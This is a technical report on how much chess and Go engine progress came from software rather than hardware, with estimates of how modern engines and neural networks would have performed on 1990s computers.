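In Blass's example, each change alone is worth 500 points, but together they are worth 900, which is 100 less than the sum. In the example near the start of this report, the two changes together are worth 300 points more than the sum. In real engines, the combined gain could be larger or smaller than the sum, because draws reduce what a stronger engine gains from extra speed, while better pruning increases it.

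Over a modest range of speeds, it may hardly matter whether the program or the computer is upgraded first. The Swedish list rated Shredder 11 and Rybka 3 on both the Athlon and the quad-core. Rybka led by 175 points on the slower machine and 179 on the faster one, so the difference between the programs is 59% or 60% of the total, depending on the order. Rybka's lead over Fritz 11 shrank from 160 points to 135, which gives a share of 57% or 48%. But these engines were contemporaries, and the machines were only about three doublings in speed apart. Over the ten doublings in Hyatt's comparison, a small change in the lead at each doubling could add up to hundreds of points.

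Hyatt and Blass disagreed about whether to credit software or hardware for such changes. Hyatt said that faster computers had made some of his software improvements possible. In 1998, for instance, he had thought that scoring how freely each piece could move took too much computing time for Crafty. Blass replied that if an old program makes poor use of a new computer, that is a weakness of the program, and fixing it is software progress. Both descriptions are accurate. Christiano avoided the choice by treating adaptation to bigger computers as a third factor.

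### Rating points or computing?

The software share also depends on whether it is measured in rating points or in doublings of computer speed, unless every doubling adds the same number of points to both engines. Suppose each doubling adds *k* points, the new program is *G* points stronger, and the new computer is *D* doublings faster. The ratio of software to hardware is then *G* to *kD* in points and *G*/*k* to *D* in doublings, which are equal. Dailey relied on a constant gain per doubling when he converted 677 points into 11.3 doublings.

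It stops being true when each doubling of speed adds less strength than the one before, as happens in every careful test. Suppose an old program follows Laskos's rule for Houdini, and a new one plays 500 Elo points better at every node count. The old computer searches a million nodes a move and the new one a billion.

| Measure | Hardware | Software | Software share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating points | 630 | 500 | 44% |
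| Doublings, at the old program's level on the old computer | 10 | 4.2 | 30% |
| Doublings, at the new program's level on the new computer | 10 | 19.7 | 66% |

The new program needs about 56,000 nodes a move to match the old program running on the old computer, an 18-fold saving. The old program would need about 840,000 times as many nodes as the new computer can search to match the new program running on it. The programs are 500 points apart on both computers, but the thousandfold gain in computer speed is larger than the software gain by the first measure and far smaller by the second. The last row goes well beyond anything Laskos tested, so its exact value is unreliable, but the diminishing returns do imply that the software gain is larger on the faster computer.

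The published comparisons show a similar contrast. In Christiano's comparison with Fritz, at the level of the 1995 champion, the 50-fold software saving equals 5.6 doublings. Hardware improved by at least ten doublings, so software's share is at most 36%. In Hippke's trial, at the level of a 2021 engine, the 32-fold software saving equals five doublings and hardware improved by only three, so software's share is 63%. The two comparisons also cover different periods, so the level of play can't explain the whole difference. Christiano had warned in his original proposal that typical measures of software progress would fall somewhere between the savings at the old and new levels, depending on the test hardware.

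## Could programmers of the 1990s have written such an engine?

A 386 was fast enough for Stockfish 8 to play at a high level. To write the engine in 1989, programmers would have needed its ideas, many of which they had. They would also have needed a way to make the ideas work on slow machines, and enough computing power to test which versions of them helped.

### Ideas known by 1995

Null-move pruning cuts off a line when one side could pass and still stand well, on the assumption that passing is nearly always worse than making a good move. Hyatt, writing in 2008, dated Don Beal's original paper on the method to around 1988. The assumption fails in zugzwang, where having to move is a disadvantage, which happens mostly in endgames. To guard against this, *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (David-Tabibi and Netanyahu, 2008) proposes that when the pass looks good enough, the engine continue the search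 at a reduced depth instead of cutting the line off.

Late move reductions shorten the search of moves that come late in an engine's ordering, usually after the first three or four. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki's *Late Move Reductions*, the engine traditionally repeats a reduced search at full depth if it finds an unexpectedly good score. An engine called Weiss, for example, shortens the search of a quiet move by

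1.35 + ln(depth) × ln(move number) / 2.75

plies. With ten plies left to search, the 20th move on the list loses nearly four of them.

The technique became popular in 2005, after it appeared in the published source code of Fruit and of Glaurung, Stockfish's predecessor. But programmers had already used it in various forms for many years. Tord Romstad, who wrote Glaurung, recalled in *Hardware vs Software* that it had been out of favour for years when he began to promote it. He persuaded only a few programmers to try it, and most of them told him it didn't work.

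Hyatt measured both techniques by switching them off in Crafty 22.9. He played each version in two runs of 31,128 games against the same four opponents. The full engine's rating averaged 2637, and it lost 42 points without null-move pruning, 44 without late move reductions and about 120 without either. H. G. Muller, another engine programmer, pointed out in *Hardware vs Software* that the gains from the two techniques are not additive. Either one alone adds about 80 points to an engine that has neither, but both together add only about 120, so they probably do partly the same job.

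VandeVondele (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200110-0231*, lists similar measurements for Stockfish, each based on 20,000 games with a margin of 3 points. The largest value he mentions, about 200 points, is for a group of rules that prune at shallow depth. Near the end of a line, these rules drop unpromising moves instead of searching them less deeply.

| Technique | When programmers had it | Points lost by switching it off |
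|---|---|---|
| Null-move pruning | About 1988 | 42 in Crafty 22.9 |
| Futility pruning | In Crafty by 1995 | About 50 in Stockfish in 2020 |
| Late move reductions | Early forms before 2005, widespread afterwards | 44 in Crafty 22.9, about 61 in Stockfish 1.8 |
| Other pruning at shallow depth | Mostly after 1995 | About 200 in Stockfish in 2020 |
| Evaluation of anything except material | Long before 1995 | 389 in Crafty 22.9 |

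These values depend on the rest of the engine. Futility pruning had been worth only about 30 points in Stockfish a year and a half earlier. The developers had since adjusted its thresholds but not its code, and VandeVondele attributes the increase to changes elsewhere in the search. A technique might therefore have been worth more or less in a 1995 engine than in a modern one.

For the last row of the table, Hyatt made Crafty count only the value of the pieces. Blass had expected a loss of around 1,000 points. Another programmer, CRoberson, had measured a loss of about 500 in a similar but much smaller test of his engine, Telepath. Muller wrote that a few simple rules, such as drawing the knights and bishops toward the centre and rewarding far-advanced pawns, recover a surprising amount of the loss. He had learned this from writing a very small engine, micro-Max. Programmers of the 1990s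 already had ideas of this kind.

According to Hyatt in *harware vs software advances*, Crafty in 1995 lacked late move reductions and the heavier forms of forward pruning. He tested features by removing them, and found that late move reductions added 44 points to an engine that already had null-move pruning. That is about an eighth of the 360 points Crafty gained between 1995 and 2010, and less than it gained from one doubling of speed. The rest of the gain presumably came from heavier pruning, better scoring of king safety and many smaller changes.

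Hyatt didn't count most of those smaller changes as software progress. In *Hardware vs Software* he defined a software improvement as a previously unknown idea that makes a program significantly stronger, and excluded the tuning of evaluation numbers, which brings "an elo here, an elo there". Matthew Hull agreed, comparing tuning to finding a pleasing combination of dial settings on a synthesizer. A member called krazyken objected that tuning certainly isn't a hardware improvement. What programmers could have done in 1995 depends less on this label than on how much computing the work required. One person can come up with an idea without a computer, but finding good settings for hundreds of numbers takes a great many games.

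### Would the ideas have worked on slow machines?

Christiano's proposal, *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, splits progress into three factors: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He thought published information was enough to separate the first two, but not to measure the third. He wanted to isolate the first factor because he hoped to learn what heavy investment in software research might achieve in AI.

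Besides the main prize of $10,000, Christiano offered at least $1,000 for any plausible version of the experiment and $100 to $1,000 for desk research, such as estimating how much people had spent on developing chess engines. When a reader pointed him to Hippke's 2020 tests, he said he would probably pay $1,000 for them. To earn the full prize, someone still had to run old engines on new hardware, publish the data and method, and control more carefully for memory and endgame tables.

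In Christiano's design, the third factor, adaptation, is the difference between the compute savings at the old and new levels of play. His later comparison with Fritz gives a saving of about 50-fold at the old level, but nobody has measured the saving at the new level, so there is still no reliable number for adaptation.

The old-level match also needs a modern engine that suits a slow computer. Christiano asked for the engine that works best on "teensy computers", and would have preferred one from a team that still worked on the problem. One reader expected adaptation to be a large part of progress, because modern engines use very large hash tables and old ones were built for little memory. But in the Stockfish developers' tests, cutting the hash table to 1 MB weakened the engine by less than one doubling of speed strengthens it at a Pentium's node budget.

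Another possible form of adaptation is a search method that helps only at high speed. In *Hardware vs Software*, Michael Sherwin guessed that late move reductions might hurt an engine on slow hardware by making it miss simple tactics that it would still find on a faster machine. Blass replied that the reductions usually help an engine find simple tactics sooner. Another participant suspected that null-move pruning and late move reductions help only once the search reaches some depth.

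Hyatt's removal tests provide some evidence, although he ran them on modern computers. Crafty searched about a million nodes per second on his cluster, or roughly 250,000 nodes a move in his usual games of ten seconds a side plus a tenth of a second per move. A 90 MHz Pentium of 1995, at 20,000 nodes per second, could do the same search in 12 or 13 seconds. Late move reductions gained 44 points at that node count, so they should have helped a Pentium in all but the fastest games. At tournament pace, the Pentium would have searched 14 times as many nodes per move as Crafty did in Hyatt's usual games.

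VandeVondele's Stockfish tests used the same time limits. At one or two million nodes per second, these allow searches between the tournament budgets of a 386 and a 75 MHz Pentium. The large value of shallow-depth pruning was therefore also measured in searches of a size that early-1990s computers could manage. But a technique's value can change with thinking time. VandeVondele tried two techniques at different time limits and found, to his surprise, that the gain from futility pruning varied considerably. The gain from singular extensions, which search a move more deeply when it is clearly better than every alternative, varied much less.

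Hyatt and Stanisavljevic both reported tests in *value of LMR and null-move*, during a dispute over how much late move reductions help in longer games. Hyatt had found that removing the technique from Stockfish 1.8 lost about 50 points. Ed Schröder thought Hyatt's games were too short to show its full strength. In Schröder's match at 15 minutes, the complete engine beat the version without it with 37 wins, 56 draws and 7 losses, a gap of 108 points with a margin of error of about 45. Hyatt then tested at ten minutes a side plus ten seconds per move, with four other engines in the field, and after more than 1,000 games the gap was 61 points. Hyatt's figure is probably closer to the true value, because Schröder's came entirely from an engine playing a version of itself, which tends to enlarge the gap. The technique gained little or nothing from games ten times as long.

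Engines may not need much retuning for slower machines either. In *Adjustable search pruning depending on time control*, Halbersma quotes Larry Kaufman, who believed that Stockfish was the only leading engine whose formula for late move reductions took search depth into account. Kaufman had never found any benefit from doing so in tests of his own engine, Komodo.

Hyatt's example is harder to assess. In 1998 he thought that evaluating mobility, the freedom of each piece to move, took too much computing time. Blass counted such adaptation to faster hardware as software progress, but that doesn't show whether the mobility term would have strengthened an engine on a slow machine. Stockfish also scores mobility, and it searched 6,200 nodes per second on a real 75 MHz Pentium. Crafty's 1995 speed, scaled to the same chip, was nearly 17,000. Even at the slower rate, Stockfish 8 appears far stronger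 than the programs of 1995. A thorough evaluation was evidently practical on such a machine, although no one has tested mobility separately on an old one.

Memory and storage were stricter limits than speed on the smallest computers. Thorsten Czub, a long-time collector of chess computers, argues in *The future of computer chess* that hash tables and bitboards came with 16-bit processors and were impractical on 8-bit machines. Large opening books became practical only with floppy disks and CDs. Most of these limits no longer applied to PCs by 1995.

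### How many games does an improvement take?

A program's author must also recognise an improvement when it appears. From the formula for the margin of error, the number of games needed to reduce the margin to the size of a gain of *g* points is

*n* = (680 / *g*)² × (1 − *D*)

where *D* is the share of draws. The table applies this to three changes, assuming that 20% of Crafty's games and 50% of Stockfish's are drawn. The fast games last ten minutes and the tournament games four hours, and the programmer plays one game at a time.

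| Change | Gain | Games | Time in fast games | Time at tournament pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late move reductions in Crafty | 44 | 190 | 1.3 days | 1 month |
| A better order for trying captures in Crafty | 7 | 7,600 | 7 weeks | 3.4 years |
| A typical recent change to Stockfish | 2 | 58,000 | 13 months | 26 years |

Programmers of 1995 could therefore have tested late move reductions, provided they played a couple of hundred games. With 50 games, the margin of error would have been about 85 points, almost twice the gain. This may be one reason programmers who tried the technique concluded that it didn't work, although poor implementations could also explain their results. But hardly anyone with a single PC could have confirmed a gain of 2 points. Blass accepted in 2008 that part of the progress in software came from the extra testing that faster computers allowed.

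Stockfish's developers deal with this problem through Fishtest, a system that spreads test games over volunteers' computers. When a developer submits a change, each volunteer's computer downloads the current and changed versions, compiles both, plays a batch of games between them and uploads the results. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki, Fishtest started in early 2013 and had 2,226 testers and 363 developers by July 2024. In Fishtest's first 12 months, Stockfish gained 120 Elo points and reached the top of the main rating lists.

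The system doesn't fix the number of games in advance. It repeatedly compares how well the results so far fit two hypotheses, for instance that the change adds nothing or that it adds about 2 Elo. The comparison takes the form

LLR = ln [ probability of the results if the gain is 2 / probability if the gain is 0 ]

and the test stops when this log-likelihood ratio reaches 2.94 or −2.94. Since 2.94 is the natural logarithm of 19, a change passes when the results are 19 times as likely under the hypothesis of a gain. The chance of a wrong decision is then about 5% if one of the two hypotheses is exactly true. Clear improvements and clear failures finish quickly, while changes close to the borderline take longest.

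A change by Geschwentner (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20251228-1355*, shows how many games it can take to test a small improvement. It strengthens late move reductions in positions where the engine predicts that no move will be good enough. The change first passed a test of 141,120 short games, with 36,860 wins, 36,390 losses and the rest drawn. It then had to pass a second test, with games about six times as long, that compared the hypotheses of a 0.5-point gain and a 2.5-point gain. That test took another 66,576 games. The scores correspond to gains of 1.2 Elo in the short games and 2.0 in the long ones.

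If each side makes 60 moves and uses all its time, a short game takes 32 seconds and a long one takes 192. The two tests together would take one modern processor core about 200 days. A modern core runs Stockfish roughly 300 times as fast as a 75 MHz Pentium, so one Pentium would have needed about 160 years for the same searches. Even if all 2,226 testers had each run a Pentium day and night, testing this one change would have taken almost four weeks.

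A 1995 programmer could have tested with much smaller searches, but the results might not have applied to tournament games. Even in Fishtest's short games, the engine searches about as many nodes per move as a PC of the early 1990s searched in three minutes.

By late 2026, Fishtest had used more than 20,900 years of processor time to play over 10.3 billion games. That averages 64 seconds a game, which is consistent with the estimate for Geschwentner's change. At the same speed ratio, the total is about six million Pentium-years. It includes tests of ideas that failed. It also includes duplicate tests, which a better-organised project might avoid.

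Very few places in the 1990s had enough computing power for a few such tests. Geschwentner's two tests involved around 35 trillion nodes at two million per second, which is about three days of searching at Deep Blue's average speed in 1997. Deep Blue's nodes were different and much of its search was built into its chips, so IBM couldn't have tested this particular change on it. But the machine was fast enough for its team to have tuned evaluation weights on a large scale.

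Engines also improved a great deal before mass testing. Fruit 2.2.1 came out a little over seven years before Fishtest began. Its Swedish rating on the Athlon was 2830. Older engines gained about 240 points when they moved from the 90 MHz Pentium to that machine, so Fruit would rate about 2590 on the Pentium, roughly 340 points above Fritz 3. This estimate is rough because Fruit may have gained more or less from the faster machine than older engines did. Fruit's author also had computers of the 2000s to test it on. Still, a large improvement on the programs of 1995 evidently didn't require billions of test games.

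### What the networks cost

With neural networks, an engine's play depends even more on computing done during development. Stockfish uses only the ordinary processor during a game, but its developers trained the network for version 14, in 2021, on billions of positions from Leela Chess Zero, using a trainer that runs on graphics processors, according to the Chessprogramming Wiki. For version 18, the developers said their training process handles more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. Version 19 has another new network design and gained up to 44 points over version 18, according to Stockfish's release notes.

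A chess position takes up about 32 bytes if each square uses half a byte. A hundred billion positions would therefore need 3.2 terabytes, or several thousand ordinary hard disks of 1995. If a Pentium could process one position in a hundredth of a second, a single pass through the data would take 32 years, and training normally takes several passes. This doesn't include the time needed to produce Leela's evaluations.

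Training a smaller network would have been more feasible. Stockfish's first networks, in 2020, learned from far fewer positions. At the same assumed speed, one Pentium would have needed 12 days for a pass through 100 million positions. Scoring each position with a one-second search would have taken just over three years, or about a month on 40 machines. A university or a large company could have managed that. But the resulting network would have been weaker than today's, and programmers of shogi, or Japanese chess, didn't develop the design that makes such networks fast on an ordinary processor until decades later.

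Leela Chess Zero and the Go engine KataGo use larger networks that learn mainly from games the engine plays against itself. They follow AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program, which reached Stockfish 8's level after four hours of training. It trained for only nine hours in total, but DeepMind used thousands of specialised chips at once. Leela's developers got their training games from volunteers' computers.

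With KataGo, David Wu greatly reduced the computation needed for this kind of training. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), he reported that KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, a leading earlier engine, after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, or about a year and a half of work for one processor. Even at a tenth of its peak speed, such a processor does more than 100,000 times as many calculations per second as a 90 MHz Pentium. The training would therefore have taken one Pentium at least 150,000 years, or 10,000 Pentiums at least 15 years.

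Responding to Christiano's proposal, a reader familiar with Go engines argued that this cost undermines the whole comparison. The reader thought Go programs had improved mainly because new hardware made neural networks practical, and that the algorithms themselves came from comparatively old literature. Christiano replied that he still expected the returns to research in one field to be evidence about the returns in others.

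In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how much computing during play can be replaced by more computing in training. He used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board of hexagons, because its rules are simple and its board can be any size. Jones trained many AlphaZero-style players on small boards with different amounts of computing, then let them search for different lengths of time before each move. A player trained with ten times as much computing needed only about one-fifteenth as much during play to reach the same strength. This trade-off ends when the player evaluates the network only once per move, because there is no search left to remove.

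At that rate, a hundredfold increase in training would allow a computer about 225 times slower to play equally well. The training happens once and saves computation on every move of every later game. An engine may therefore play well on an old computer partly because it was trained on a much larger one. Jones measured this ratio on small Hex boards, using programs that learned everything from their own games, so it can't be applied directly to chess or to Stockfish's hand-written search.

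Using an engine from before neural networks avoids the computation needed for training, but not for testing. Stockfish 8, which Hippke used for his 1990s estimates and Christiano for the comparison with Fritz, came out more than three years after the testing system Fishtest began. John Kominek, in *The future of computer chess*, describes Fishtest as effectively a supercomputer cluster whose results the developers use on smaller machines. Separating the value of the ideas from that of the testing would require rebuilding Stockfish 8 with settings found on a 1995 budget and playing it against the original, which nobody appears to have tried.

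## How would neural-network engines for chess and Go have run on older machines?

No computer of the 1990s could have trained a modern network, but using a trained one is much easier. A trained network is a file of numbers, and an old computer with enough memory could do the same arithmetic as a new one and choose the same moves, only more slowly. Its speed would depend on how many arithmetic operations the network needs to evaluate one position, which ranges from about 36,000 for Stockfish's first networks to more than 30 billion for a large Go network.

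### Leela Chess Zero on a Pentium

Hippke also tested Leela Chess Zero in *Measuring hardware overhang*, and put it at about 3,000 Elo on a 200 MHz Pentium under tournament conditions. Stockfish 8 reached that level with about half the computation. Leela lost more strength than Stockfish on slow processors and gained slightly more from extra speed on fast ones. In the discussion under *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Hippke wondered whether all neural networks behave this way, because they need a certain amount of memory to run at all. If so, old machines would have had a smaller overhang for neural networks than for hand-written engines.

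The figure of 3,000 seems too high for a real Pentium. Hippke doesn't name the network he used, and networks differ enormously in how much computation they need. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent Leela network with 191 million parameters that needs 7.6 billion operations to evaluate one position. If a 200 MHz Pentium completed one operation every four clock cycles, it would do 9 billion in three minutes, enough to evaluate one position per move. The parameters alone would take up 764 MB at four bytes each, far more memory than such a PC had.

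A network that needed a sixtieth of the operations would allow about 70 evaluations per move, but it would judge positions less well. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), the main network rated about 3,114 with 10,000 searches a move and 3,251 with 100,000, while a much smaller network trained to imitate it rated only 2,697 and 2,873. These ratings use a different scale from Hippke's, but they suggest 3,000 is optimistic for a small network with a few dozen evaluations per move.

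A network of this kind is much stronger than a hand-written engine that searches the same number of nodes. On Hippke's ladder, Stockfish 8 rates about 2,300 with 10,000 nodes a move and 2,900 with 100,000, roughly 800 and 350 points below the main network at the same node counts. Both gaps are uncertain because the ratings are on different scales.

However, node counts don't show how much more computation the neural network needs per node than Stockfish. At 6,200 nodes per second, the 75 MHz Pentium used about 12,000 clock cycles for each Stockfish node. One evaluation of the 191-million-parameter network would take 30 billion cycles at the assumed rate. Stockfish could search 2.5 million nodes in that time, which corresponds to a rating of about 3,240 on the ladder. On a machine this slow, the hand-written engine is clearly the better choice.

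### How NNUE keeps its network cheap

NNUE, the design of Stockfish's network, relies on each move changing very little of the board. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) attributes the design to Nasu (2018).

The inputs are yes-or-no statements that combine the position of a king with that of one other piece, such as "my king is on g1 and my knight is on f3". The version in Stockfish 12 has about 41,000 of them, of which at most 30 can be true at once. Each input has its own list of 256 numbers, and the first layer of the network adds up the lists of all the true inputs. When the knight moves from f3 to e5, one statement becomes false and another becomes true, so the engine only has to correct the old total:

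new total = old total − list for the knight on f3 + list for the knight on e5

The engine keeps one total from each side's point of view. Updating both after an ordinary move takes 1,024 additions and subtractions, whereas rebuilding them from scratch with 30 pieces would take 15,360. A king move takes more work because it changes every statement about that king, so the engine has to rebuild that side's total.

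The remaining layers are small enough to recompute every time. They take 17,440 multiplications (512 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32) and about as many additions. The whole evaluation takes roughly 36,000 operations, about 200,000 times fewer than the large Leela network needs.

The lists for the inputs account for nearly all of the network's 20 MB or so, which was too much for a typical 486. A PC with 32 MB could have held this version, with little room left for the hash table, although a reader of Christiano's proposal thought that NNUE needed more memory than any 1997 machine had. Speed would have been a bigger problem. Recent processors do dozens of these small multiplications at once, while the original Pentium did them one at a time. Even at one multiplication per clock cycle, a 75 MHz Pentium could complete at most 4,300 evaluations per second, with no time left for the additions or the search.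 Stockfish with its hand-written evaluation managed 6,200 nodes per second, including the search.

NNUE could still have been worth using on such a PC. In Meloni's larger searches, Stockfish needed up to 16 times as many nodes without the network, so at tournament pace the network would have made the engine stronger overall unless it slowed the engine by more than that.

### Chess without search

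A computer that can run a network only once per move can still use it to play, because most chess networks also output a probability for each legal move. The program plays the most probable one. Alternatively, it can evaluate the position after each legal move, which takes about 20 times as much computation. Monroe and colleagues compared both methods in a tournament with 200 games between each pair of players.

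| Network | Method | Elo | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Leela network (2026) | Most probable move | 2374 | 7.6 billion |
| New Leela network (2026) | Evaluate every move | 2466 | 152 billion |
| Older Leela network | Most probable move | 2096 | 12.5 billion |
| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues (2024) | Evaluate every move | 2299 | 427 billion |

The new network beat the 2024 one by 75 points with 1/56 of the computation, so software that plays without search has also improved rapidly. Part of the gain comes from a design that accounts for how chess pieces move. In a separate test on small networks, this design matched a conventional one with about 60% of the computation.

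Comparing these ratings with human ones is harder. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) point out that the 2024 program in the last row of the table was rated 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other engines. They write that nobody has tested any of these networks at classical time limits. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes an exhibition in which a Leela network without search won all five games against a player rated above 2100.

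Miłosz and colleagues also tried to improve a Leela network by letting it play itself without search. The share of puzzles it solved rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, but its playing strength barely changed. A version they trained only on puzzles lost about 260 Elo points, so puzzle scores are a poor guide to how well such a network would play on an old computer.

### From random games to networks in Go

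In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to surround more of the board. A typical position has far more legal moves than one in chess, and programmers never found a simple formula that scored positions well. Before neural networks, the best programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of a position by playing random games from it.

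The program starts from the current position and follows the moves that have done best so far, while also trying some that it has rarely visited. A common rule is to choose the move with the highest value of

*w* / *n* + *c* × √(ln *N* / *n*)

where *w* is the number of wins after this move, *n* the number of times the program has tried it, *N* the number of visits to the position before it, and *c* a constant. When the program reaches a position that it hasn't stored yet, it plays more or less random moves for both sides until the game ends. It then adds the result to the record of every position along the way. After thousands of such games, it plays the move it has visited most.

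A single random game provides very little information. If each side wins about half the games, the standard error of the win rate after *n* games is 0.5 / √*n*, or 5 percentage points after 100 games and half a point after 10,000. Even after many games, the estimate can still be wrong because random players often miss the one reply that saves a group of stones.

AlphaGo guided this search with two neural networks. One assigned a probability to each move, and the other estimated the chance of winning from a position. AlphaGo still played some quick games to the end, but later programs such as AlphaGo Zero, KataGo and Leela Zero dropped them and used one network for both jobs. In these programs a playout is one step of the tree search, and it usually costs one network evaluation. They choose moves to explore by a rule of the form

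*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

where *Q* is the average estimate of winning after the move and *P* is the network's probability for it. Suppose that *c* is 1 and the program has already visited the position 100 times. An untried move with a probability of 40% gets a bonus of 4, and one with a probability of 0.1% gets 0.01. The program therefore spends its first playouts on a few sensible moves, while the older method needed many random games just to find out which moves were sensible.

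### How strong is one playout?

With one playout per move, the program evaluates the current position and plays the most probable move. A rating measured on a modern computer therefore also applies to an old one, provided the game allows enough time to evaluate each position.

A reader commented under Christiano's proposal in 2021 that KataGo held a 5 dan rank on the Online Go Server with one processor core and one playout per move. Amateur Go ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan up to 9 dan on most servers. The reader gave no account name, network or game record, so the claim is unverified.

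Better evidence comes from KGS, another Go server. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) lists three KataGo accounts that played there without search. They ranked 31st, 32nd and 35th, close to several of Europe's hundred best players. People may play less carefully online than in tournaments, and they can play a bot repeatedly until they find its weaknesses. A post in the forum thread *What is the strength of KataGo?* puts a fairly modern network at 8 dan on KGS with minimum search, but the writer is repeating someone else's result.

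*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* also estimates the strength of a KataGo network without search by working down from a much stronger program. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. The calculation assumes that it would rate at least 4,245 with 80,000 playouts, about 400 points above the best human, and adds 150 for a later version. The best KataGo network of 2019 was about as strong as that version. The newer network, playing without search, won only 27 of 3,200 games against the 2019 one at 1,600 playouts, a gap of about 823 points. Going from 1,600 playouts to 80,000 is worth about another 834. The estimate is therefore

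4,395 − 823 − 834 = 2,738

which is the level of a weak professional.

By the same method, the network would rate about 3,063 with eight playouts, among the world's top 500 players. It would be superhuman beyond 128 playouts and rate about 4,500 with 512. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a later paper that uses a different KataGo-type network, estimates a rating of 3,951 with only 64 playouts, slightly above the best human rating of 3,845 in the earlier paper. Both papers start from the same figure of 2,738, so the later estimate isn't an independent check.

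These ratings could be wrong by hundreds of points. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* estimates the rating of an AlphaZero program with 800 playouts at 3,174, 3,419 or 3,813, depending on which older program and setting are used to link it to human players. Most of KataGo's gains from extra playouts were also measured in games between KataGo networks, which probably exaggerate the differences. Because the calculation works down from a superhuman program, exaggerated differences would make the network without search look weaker than it is.

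A rating is also a poor guide to how a network loses. According to the post on KGS strength, a bot at mid-professional level makes many mistakes that good amateurs can see, but makes up for them with an exceptional sense of the whole board.

All the KGS accounts and the estimate of 2,738 involve a large network of 40 blocks. A block is a pair of layers, and a network with more blocks is usually stronger but slower. Smaller networks have produced these results:

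- **20 blocks.** In *KataGo V1.3*, a forum member matched KataGo at one playout against Zen 7, a commercial program, at a setting of about 4 dan. KataGo won 19–1. With so few games, its lead could be anything from about 190 Elo points to more than 1,000.
- **15 blocks.** The developer of a Go app for phones wrote in *New android app "BadukAI"* (2020) that this network probably wouldn't get much stronger than 4 dan with one playout.
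- **9 blocks.** *Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go* puts the network of another program, Golois, at 4 dan on KGS. It didn't always play its first choice, because its author had added some randomness.

Forum members have also tested KataGo with a little search. In the thread about the phone app, the 40-block network used seven playouts and beat Zen 7, at its 9 dan setting, 4–0. In *KataGo V1.3*, a member looked for the weakest program that had beaten a professional over a real board and chose an early Leela Zero network with 4,000 playouts. KataGo won all four games with 400 playouts. A program would beat an equal opponent 4–0 about once in 16 matches, so these scores suggest that KataGo was stronger but don't show by how much.

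### Older programs on large machines

The 2021 comment's claim that older engines couldn't reach 5 dan even on large clusters is too strong, at least for KGS, where Zen reached 5 dan in 2011 at 15 seconds a move. Ranks on the two servers don't match exactly, but the best programs before AlphaGo clearly played as well as good amateurs. In 2010 the program MogoTW beat a 5-dan professional after receiving a seven-stone handicap.

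Extra hardware helped these programs less than one might expect. Pachi, a free program that used random games, held 2 dan on the KGS Go server with a six-core processor and 3 to 4 dan with 64 machines running 22 threads each. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* estimates that the cluster played about 200 times as many random games, roughly a million per move. Nearly eight doublings in the number of games therefore gained Pachi one or two ranks. The gain was this small partly because the search was divided among separate machines.

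Pachi seemed to benefit much more in matches between computers than on KGS. It gained 638 Elo points when the number of random games rose from 10,000 to 100,000. This is a reason to be cautious about Go ratings that come only from games between programs.

A large network doesn't need more computation per move than Pachi's cluster used. A random game lasts a few hundred moves, and each move takes at least a few hundred instructions to choose and play, so a million games take at least 100 billion instructions. Without search, the 40-block network evaluates the position once per move, which takes 33 billion operations. It still plays several ranks better than the cluster because of the computation already done in training.

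### What one evaluation costs

KataGo's smallest standard network has 6 blocks and 96 channels, which means that it stores 96 numbers for each point of the board. Each block has two layers. To compute one new number, a layer combines the 96 numbers at that point with those at its eight neighbours, which takes 9 × 96 multiplications and about as many additions. For the whole network,

operations = 2 × (2 × 6) × 9 × 96² × 361 ≈ 0.72 billion

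The 361 is the number of points on the board, and the first 2 counts additions as well as multiplications. Measurements in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* give 0.70 billion operations per evaluation. A computer doing 0.1 billion operations a second would need about 7 seconds for one evaluation and could complete about four playouts in 30 seconds.

None of the Go tests above ran on an old computer. The following table is arithmetic for three assumed machines, each of which achieves a quarter of its theoretical speed:

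- **A PC of about 1998**, with one 400 MHz core that does one floating-point operation per cycle, for an effective 0.1 billion a second.
- **A PC of about 2006**, with two 2.4 GHz cores that each do eight operations per cycle, for an effective 9.6 billion a second.
- **An early programmable graphics card**, also from about 2006, with 128 units at 1.35 GHz that each do two operations per cycle, for an effective 86 billion a second.

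| Network (blocks × channels) | Billion operations per evaluation | Memory for the network | Evaluations in 30 seconds, 1998 PC | 2006 PC | Graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 96 | 0.70 | 4 MB | 4 | 410 | 3,700 |
| 10 × 128 | 2.1 | 12 MB | 1.4 | 140 | 1,200 |
| 15 × 192 | 7.1 | 40 MB | 0.4 | 41 | 370 |
| 20 × 256 | 16.8 | 94 MB | 0.2 | 17 | 150 |
| 40 × 256 | 33.4 | 189 MB | 0.1 | 9 | 78 |

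The memory figures assume four bytes for each number in the blocks. The search tree and intermediate results add little at these playout counts. A 1998 PC with 64 MB could hold the 15-block network but not the larger ones. Storing each number in one byte would shrink the 40-block network to 47 MB, which might just fit. A typical 486, with 4 to 8 MB, could hold at most the smallest network.

Calculations on modern chips suggest that the quarter-speed assumption is too generous for small networks on a graphics card. In *"A Master of Go", iOS/iPadOS Go AI app*, a forum member measured KataGo on several tablets. An iPad Pro with Apple's A12X chip made 342 evaluations per second with the 6-block network and 93 with a 20-block one. Using the operation counts in the table, that is 0.24 trillion operations per second with the small network and 1.6 trillion with the larger one. The small network probably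 leaves much of a parallel chip idle. An old single-core PC has no such parallel hardware, so this should affect its figures less.

### How well would the old machines have played?

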